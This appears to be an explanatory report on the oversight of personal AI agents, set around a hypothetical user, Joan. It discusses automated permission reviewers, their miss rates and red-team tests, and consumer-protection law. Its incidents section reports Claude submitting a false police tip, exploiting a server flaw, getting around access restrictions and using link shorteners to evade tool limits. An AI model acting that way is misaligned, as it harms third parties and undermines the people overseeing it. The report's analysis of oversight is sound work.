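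What the chatbot reads also matters. Anthropic designed the automated reviewer for Claude Code so that it doesn't see the agent's own explanations, because a persuasive one could lead to a bad decision. In the company's tests, the reviewer also did worse when it saw those explanations together with the results of the agent's actions. Joan could partly follow this approach by giving the chatbot the contract without the dot's summary.

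All of this assumes that Joan thinks to ask. A chatbot is no better able to deal with a fault that nobody reports than the HomeNet help desk was.

### How an automated reviewer decides

The supplier's checks run whether or not Joan asks. Anthropic has described its own in some detail, and they work roughly like this:

1. The agent proposes an action, and the software decides whether it needs checking. In Claude Code, reading a file doesn't, and neither does editing one inside the user's project.
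2. For any other action, an AI model receives the user's messages, the agent's earlier actions and the new proposal. It makes a quick decision and leans towards blocking.
3. If the quick decision is to block, the model looks again more slowly. It considers whether the action is of a forbidden kind, whether an exception applies, and whether the user asked for it.
4. If the answer is still no, the agent receives a refusal with a reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in one session, the software goes back to the user.

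The second look prevents many needless interruptions. Among 10,000 real actions Claude took for Anthropic's employees, the quick decision alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, while the full process blocked 0.4%. But the second look also lets through more actions that go further than the user wanted, raising the miss rate for these from 6.6% to the 17% mentioned earlier.

The reviewer has stopped some serious mistakes. Anthropic says that when Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The reviewer blocked this, and Claude asked the user what to do next. The same check might stop Joan's dot from posting her bank statement on a public web page if it was too large to email.

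### How often reviewers get it wrong

Anthropic paid an outside company, Apollo Research, to attack the reviewer with invented examples of dangerous behaviour. Apollo designed these examples to be more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer in response and reports that the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Independent researchers have found much higher miss rates with ordinary requests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) reported that Claude Code's reviewer missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The study used deliberately ambiguous requests, and many of the actions never reached the reviewer.

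*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) then compared the reviewers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code, a Chinese coding agent, on the same 128 tasks. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files from a set of experiments but didn't say whose. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's as well, and the reviewer approved.

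Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of the unauthorised actions, Qwen Code's 80% and Codex's 93%. The reviewers also blocked 10% to 37% of the authorised actions. None was clearly more likely to block an unauthorised action than an authorised one.

It would be unfair to blame this entirely on the reviewers. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had found while working. A careful stranger would have missed many of them too. So the researchers added a short statement of the limits to each request, for example that the agent could delete only files belonging to a particular person and project. They then had the reviewers judge the same actions again:

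| Reviewer | Unauthorised actions approved, original request | With limits stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The figures for the original requests differ slightly from those in the first run because a reviewer can judge the same action differently each time. Claude Code's reviewer missed 13 of its 24 unauthorised actions the first time, then 10 and 16 when it judged them two more times.

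Using a stronger model as the reviewer did little to help, since it still couldn't enforce a rule that nobody had told it. Codex's reviewer missed 82 of 84 unauthorised actions, up from 77, and Qwen Code's missed 26 of 35, up from 25. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict in the second stage, which the software treats as a block. Claude Code also blocked many more harmless actions for the same reason.

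Telling the agent the limits worked better than relying on the reviewer. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with the limits in the request, none of the three agents proposed an unauthorised action. But those limits were complete because they came from the answer key. Joan and her nephew would have to think of their own, and people tend to remember things like the landline only after losing them.

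A user's stated limits didn't always decide whether an action went ahead either. Codex's reviewer rates both how well the user has authorised an action and how much harm it could do. In one run it rated 30 medium-risk actions as poorly authorised but still approved 16 of them, mostly on the grounds that the effects were small or reversible. A supplier may be right that archiving an email is reversible, but that doesn't help Joan much if she has told the dot to leave her pension letters alone and doesn't know that one needs restoring.

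Qwen Code used the same AI model as agent and reviewer, which could lead both to make the same mistakes. Codex used two different models, and its reviewer missed more. But each reviewer judged its own agent's actions, so the comparison can't show whether separate models are safer.

These are all coding agents. Similar figures for dots or for Sentinel, the agent that watches Muse, don't seem to be public. Joan's requests are probably more like the ambiguous tasks than Apollo's attacks, since a request like "Find me a cheaper internet contract" leaves most of her limits unstated.

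### What the supplier can't see

Suppose Joan knows two Margarets. She asks her dot to tell Margaret she can't come on Thursday, and the dot emails the wrong one. A reviewer that sees only Joan's request and the outgoing email would find that they match. Anthropic accepts a similar weakness in Claude Code. If the user never named a particular job, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's ID or made it up.

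Giving the reviewer more information would solve part of this problem. In a separate test with a range of AI models, Yang and colleagues found that reviewers given clear limits missed 9% of unauthorised actions, but only 2% when they could also read what the agent had looked up. For Joan, that would mean letting the reviewer read her address book and probably her email. It might then find that only one Margaret had invited her for Thursday.

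Some of what matters to a user isn't recorded. If the dot buys a $35 kettle from a genuine shop and Joan has approved the purchase, every record shows a success. The supplier can't know that she wanted one light enough to lift with arthritis in her wrist. It may find out if she returns the kettle through the dot, but if she puts it in a cupboard and keeps using her old one, the purchase will still look like a success.

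A supplier has one advantage over any relative, because it can see many customers at once and discover patterns that no relative could find from one account. If a fake shop deceived a few hundred dots, for example, OpenAI could block it for all the others.

When someone loses control of an account, the supplier can also reset the password, sign out other devices and cut the agent's connections to other apps. But it first has to decide who the owner is. That is hard if a relative has been logging in as the owner for two years, because the relative's laptop may look more like the owner's than the real one does.

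### Errors that Anthropic missed

Companies that build AI agents have far more expertise than Joan or her nephew, and their own agents' errors still escape them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of unwanted behaviour by Claude:

- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
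- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
- It got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access code.
- It used link-shortening services to avoid limits on the tool it used to fetch web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact".

One of the forms went to the Philadelphia police. On 18 July, during an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It came to a page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip saying it might have seen someone "matching the description" in the area. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the page contained no description of the killer.

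The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not learn of it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, more than eleven weeks after Claude had sent it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Bot Mutiny gives the delay as two months. The spam filter prevented any harm to the investigation, but it also meant that no detective called to ask about the tip, and such a call might have exposed the error within days.

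For the test, Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but hadn't forbidden submitting forms. The specialists testing the agent had left out a limit that seems obvious afterwards, much as users did in their requests in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of security tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained access to other organisations' computer systems without permission. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search relied on an AI agent and missed a set of records that contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff noticed the gap in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.

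Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes checks the company has since added. One is software that detects an attempt to escape a testing environment, blocks it, ends the task and alerts a person. After the false tip and the other cases, the company also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. Switching off access wouldn't work for Joan's dot, which needs the internet to do its job.

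Anthropic also widened its search for security incidents to about 481 million records. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million records that had them. Anthropic found the same four incidents and no others as serious. It could search so many records because, like the maker of a virus scanner, it knew what signs to look for, but Joan's misfiled pension letter would leave no such signs.

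## What designers and laws assume about the person in charge

Even Anthropic's specialists miss some of their agents' errors, yet most safeguards on a personal agent depend on its user. Permission prompts, activity logs and pause buttons are all designed for a competent person who is watching the agent, understands what it is doing and can stop it in time. Joan can press pause, but she may not know when to do it.

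### Whether agents weaken their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that using an agent weakens the abilities a person needs to oversee it. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared to take over when the machine fails. An agent's user is also trying to get a task done while supervising the agent that is doing it. The agent produces plans and intermediate results faster than she can read them, and she is prone to approval fatigue.

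User fatigue could also affect the agents. Suppliers often train AI models on people's reactions, and a tired user tends to approve whatever reads smoothly. If the supplier counts each approval as a success, later versions may get better at sounding convincing without getting better at the work. Mitchell and colleagues describe this loop as a possibility and don't show it happening in a product.

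Much of their evidence comes from professional work and from people writing with chatbots, which are quite different from sorting a pensioner's email. Joan's most useful knowledge is about her own life, and it won't fade the way a programmer's skills might. But she gained some of it by doing the tasks herself. When she opened her own post, she knew that her pension fund sent a letter every April and roughly what she paid for the internet. After a year with the dot, she may know neither, so she wouldn't notice if the April letter didn't come.

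One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people something to read, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan that is already running. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Joan may still adapt somewhat, by learning that her dot is good with bills and bad with presents. But people can also adapt by clicking faster, as many of the practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey seem to have done.

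The remedies are a bigger problem for Joan. Mitchell and colleagues divide them between agent developers and the organisations that use agents. An organisation can enforce breaks, move people between tasks, train them, have a second person review important actions, and make sure whoever checks the agent doesn't benefit from approving its work. Joan has no colleague to take over from her, and she benefits from the purchases she approves.

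### The case for keeping user approval

Mitchell and colleagues want agents to keep asking for approval, but less often and at better moments. They recommend "bounded autonomy", which means deciding in advance what an agent may do alone so that people can save their attention for decisions that need it. They also recommend "action gating", which requires the agent to get explicit confirmation before a step with serious consequences. The agent may offer several options instead of one to accept or reject. Joan's dot could file newsletters without asking. For the internet contract, it could show her three offers and what each one leaves out.

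The best reason to keep asking Joan to approve actions is that she knows things no automated reviewer can, such as which kettle she can lift. In Yan's experiment, people who judged every action still blocked about 60% of the ones they hadn't requested. A prompt is also the last chance to stop an irreversible action, such as permanently deleting an email.

Other changes might make Joan's approval more useful. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, so that it doesn't sway them. Before the dot proposes a new internet contract, Joan could write down what she needs from it, such as "keep my phone number", and then compare the offer with her note. But she might forget to include the phone, and then the exercise wouldn't help.

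Such measures slow people down, and Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users may like a system less when it stops them relying on it too much. A supplier that adds these measures could therefore lose customers to one that doesn't. It is also risky to read much into approval, since Joan's click is weak evidence that she understood the contract.

### The overseer in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has an unusually detailed description of the competent overseer. Suppose for a moment that Joan has moved to Dublin. For the AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* lists what the people in charge must be able to do:

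- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect unexpected behaviour
- stay aware that people tend to rely on such systems too much
- interpret the system's output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

The company that makes the system must design it so that people can oversee it. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

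Joan would have none of these duties. The European Commission's *Article 3* excludes anyone using AI in "a personal non-professional activity" from the definition of a deployer. Article 2 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, confirms that private users don't have a deployer's obligations. It is sensible not to penalise a pensioner for failing to train herself, but the exemption doesn't pass the duty to anybody else. A household can therefore leave a high-risk system to whoever owns the account, even though an employer would have to put a trained person in charge of it.

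The dot probably wouldn't count as high-risk anyway, because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control, and doesn't include ordering kettles. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, also delays the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already on sale by those dates will be exempt unless their designs change significantly.

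The same regulation relaxes a duty on companies that make or use AI. They previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now have to take measures to support their staff's learning. Neither version of the duty covers customers. Under the regulation, the Commission and national governments are expected to offer training and information, which might eventually reach someone like Joan through a library or an evening class.

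### Who answers for an agent's mistakes

The AI Act leaves consumer law in place, and consumer law matters more to Joan because it helps decide who pays when something goes wrong. The law is clearest when a business uses an agent to deal with its customers. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are responsible for an agent as they would be for an employee, even if another company built it. The CMA also says that someone with appropriate experience should check the agent's work regularly. A business that breaks the law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

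So if a British phone company's sales agent wrongly told a customer's agent that a contract included a landline, the phone company would be responsible. The guidance also covers companies that provide a service through an agent. In its example, a deal-comparison service's results have to be accurate and match what the customer asked for. The guidance doesn't settle who bears the loss when the results match a request that left something out.

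The CMA's research paper *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), published on the same day, comes closer to this problem. It describes a hypothetical agent that manages a person's subscriptions, looks for cheaper broadband and switches providers. It lists mistaken switches as a risk, and its suggested safeguards include confirmation before high-risk actions, good logs, and liability if the agent acts outside the customer's instructions. None of these three would have saved Joan's alarm, because she confirmed the switch herself. The paper also warns that people who delegate for a long time may get worse at noticing errors, which would make their confirmation a weaker safeguard.

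American officials have mostly pointed to existing law. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in September 2026 that this wasn't the time for new laws. Ferguson also accused people who describe agents in human terms of trying to shield companies from liability. He compared an agent to a tool, and said that when a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. The FTC, which enforces US consumer protection law, has reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR that covers safety controls on agents.

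When a company runs the agent, this comparison leads back to the company. With a private agent, it could lead either to the supplier or to Joan, who told the dot to find her a cheaper contract. Ferguson also said "audit trails tell the real story". Joan's would contain a request, a permission and an approval, and it might look exactly the same if her nephew had clicked "Allow" while logged in as her.

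American users may have the most to lose when an agent makes payments. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits customers' losses when somebody uses their bank card without authority. But the Consumer Bankers Association points out that a customer who gives her card to another person may be liable for payments she didn't intend that person to make. It thinks the same could apply to an agent, so Joan might have to pay for her dot's mistakes. The association represents banks, which might otherwise bear some of these losses, and it presents this as a possibility, not settled law.

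Mondaq's *When AI Clicks Pay* describes a possible dispute in which an agent misunderstands its user's preferences and buys a more expensive product. The user may call the charge unauthorised, while the bank and the shop may consider it valid because her agent placed the order. A clear spending limit would help her, since an agent that spends $300 under a $50 limit has plainly exceeded its instructions. It is much harder to prove that an agent should have guessed what she wanted.

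The EU has a similar gap. Busch (2026), in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, finds little in EU consumer law about how to divide such a loss between the consumer, the agent's supplier and the trader. The law assumes that a human does the buying. For example, an online shop must have the customer explicitly acknowledge, usually with a button, that ordering obliges her to pay, and it is unclear whether an agent can do this for her. Some agents order through a direct software connection that bypasses the shop's buttons, including the one for withdrawing from a contract. Busch suggests that shops might have to offer agents an equivalent way to withdraw. That wouldn't have got Joan out of her contract in Dublin, because the withdrawal period is usually 14 days and she didn't discover the problem for five weeks.

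Under European law, an agent has no will of its own, so legally the consent always comes from the user or her representative, according to Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?*. The European Law Institute, which drafts model laws, has proposed an exception. Its rules would limit holding a consumer to an assistant's actions when they depart from what she could reasonably expect, according to the institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II*.

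These rules aren't law, and Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, has questioned whether they are fair to traders when an assistant behaves unpredictably. Joan's phone company could make the same complaint, since it supplied exactly what the dot ordered and had no way of knowing about the alarm. If neither Joan nor the phone company should pay, only OpenAI is left to pay, and it didn't know about the alarm either.

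### How many errors a helper might catch

Since the law doesn't require anyone to help Joan, it makes sense to ask how much a willing relative would add. Suppose an agent makes a harmful error, and let u be the chance that the user catches it. If she misses it, a helper may still catch it, with chance h. The chance that one of them catches it is therefore:

u + (1 − u) × h

For the helper to catch an error the user has missed, four things have to be true, so h = a × s × t × d, where:

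- a is the chance that the user has a helper
- s is the chance that someone or something shows the helper the problem
- t is the chance that this happens in time to act
- d is the chance that the helper recognises the problem as an error.

As an invented example, suppose users catch 30% of harmful errors themselves (u = 0.3), and a = 0.7, s = 0.2, t = 0.5 and d = 0.6. Multiplying the last four gives h = 0.042. Out of 100 harmful errors, users catch 30, and helpers catch about three of the remaining 70.

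The agent could alert the helper when something looks wrong, much as OpenAI's Trusted Contact does for self-harm. If that raised s to 0.9 and t to 0.8, helpers would catch about 21 of the 70.

| Arrangement (invented inputs) | h | Errors caught | Gain from helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No helper | 0 | 30.0% | none |
| Helper without alerts | 0.042 | 32.9% | 2.9 points |
| Helper with alerts | 0.302 | 51.2% | 21.2 points |

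The gain without alerts is small because the helper rarely hears about the problem, and often too late when he does. Even if he were expert enough to recognise every error he saw (d = 1), the gain would rise only from 2.9 to 4.9 points.

These averages include the 30% of users who have no helper. Alerts would bring the gain to about 30 points for users who have a helper and would do nothing for those who don't.

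A helper can also set limits before any error happens. Suppose a limit set at installation, such as a spending cap, would block 20% of harmful errors. If 70% of users have a helper who sets it, the limit blocks 14% of all harmful errors without anyone having to notice them. That is almost five times the share that helpers stop without alerts. Alerts catch more in this example, but only if the helper keeps responding to them month after month.

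Blocking an unwanted purchase is also better than catching it afterward, because it leaves nothing to undo, while a purchase that Joan's nephew spots on Thursday may still need a refund. But a limit blocks some things the user wanted, and the estimate doesn't count those.

A family could use both, with the nephew setting limits at Christmas and helping with problems during the year. Without alerts, the limits would block or somebody would catch about 42% of errors, provided the limits are equally likely to block errors that are easy to notice and errors that are hard to notice. If the limits block only errors that somebody would have caught anyway, such as a $900 charge, the share stays at 33%. If they block only errors that everyone would have missed, it reaches 47%. The most valuable limits, such as a ban on permanently deleting email, are therefore those that prevent mistakes people are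 likely to miss.

### Which of these numbers anyone has measured

Researchers have measured u only in experiments, where it ranges from under 10% to over 50% depending on the task and on what they told participants to look for. None of those experiments followed users of dots, Muse or Spark at home, so 0.3 is a guess within that range.

Surveys have measured something close to a. In the 2013 Dutch survey, 73% of internet users had or might have someone to ask for help, but only 47% were sure they did. If a is 0.47, the gain with alerts falls from 21 points to 14. The true value of a could be even lower, because someone who can help with the internet may know nothing about agents.

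There seem to be no measurements of s, t or d for AI agents. s is easy to overestimate because it covers only errors that the user has missed. A call from Joan about her dead alarm therefore counts toward u. It would count toward s only if her nephew found out some other way, such as by reading the dot's log during a visit. Even 0.2 may be too high for a relative who visits twice a year. t varies with the task, since he might have eight minutes to stop a payment but several weeks to return a kettle.

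The 0.9 figure for alerts is the most optimistic input. An agent can alert the helper to an error only if some software has detected it, and automated reviewers missed most unauthorised actions when users hadn't stated their limits. If alerts reached the helper for only 30% of the errors that users miss, the gain would be 7 points. The supplier could instead send him a list of everything the agent did, which would include every error, but d would probably fall because his attention would fade too.

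Mitchell and colleagues suggest a method that could fill some of these gaps, in which an organisation plants known errors in an agent's work and checks whether the person in charge catches them. With a household's agreement, a supplier could have the agent ask to buy a jigsaw that nobody wanted, then cancel the order if the user approved it. The supplier could estimate d by showing the same request to the user's helper. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring can turn into surveillance and that a measure becomes less reliable once people are judged by it. The method also works better for prompts than for errors like the lost landline, which depend on facts about the user that the supplier doesn't have.

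### When the chances depend on each other

Even good measurements of all five inputs could give the wrong answer if each came from a separate study, because the formula only works if each chance applies to the situation that the earlier ones describe. For example, d has to be how often the helper recognises errors that the user missed, and these may well be harder than average, like the booking at the wrong hotel in the right chain. If Joan's nephew recognises 60% of all errors but only 30% of those she misses, the gain from helpers halves (with alerts, from 21 points to about 11).

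Her nephew, on the other hand, could be more likely to spot an unfamiliar app that has access to her email. Two people catch more between them when they know different things, which is one argument for a warm expert over a partner with the same habits and experience.

People who catch more errors may also be more likely to have a helper. Suppose that half of all users are skilled, catch 50% of errors and have a 90% chance of a helper, while the other half catch 10% and have a 50% chance of a helper. The averages are still 0.3 for catching an error and 0.7 for having a helper. With alerts, each group gains about 19 points, which is close to the original estimate. The skilled group then catches 69% of errors and the unskilled group 29%, so the gap between them remains about 40 points.

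If the less skilled half has the 90% chance of a helper, the skilled group catches 61% and the unskilled group 45%. In the Dutch survey, less confident people were more likely to have someone to ask, but unemployed people were less likely. A single average would hide the people who have no helper.

A helper may also change how carefully the user checks. Joan might relax once she knows her nephew is watching the dot. With the invented inputs, a user and a helper without alerts catch 34% in total, compared with 30% for the user alone. If Joan's own share fell from 30% to 25%, the two of them would catch 29.5% together, slightly less than she caught alone.
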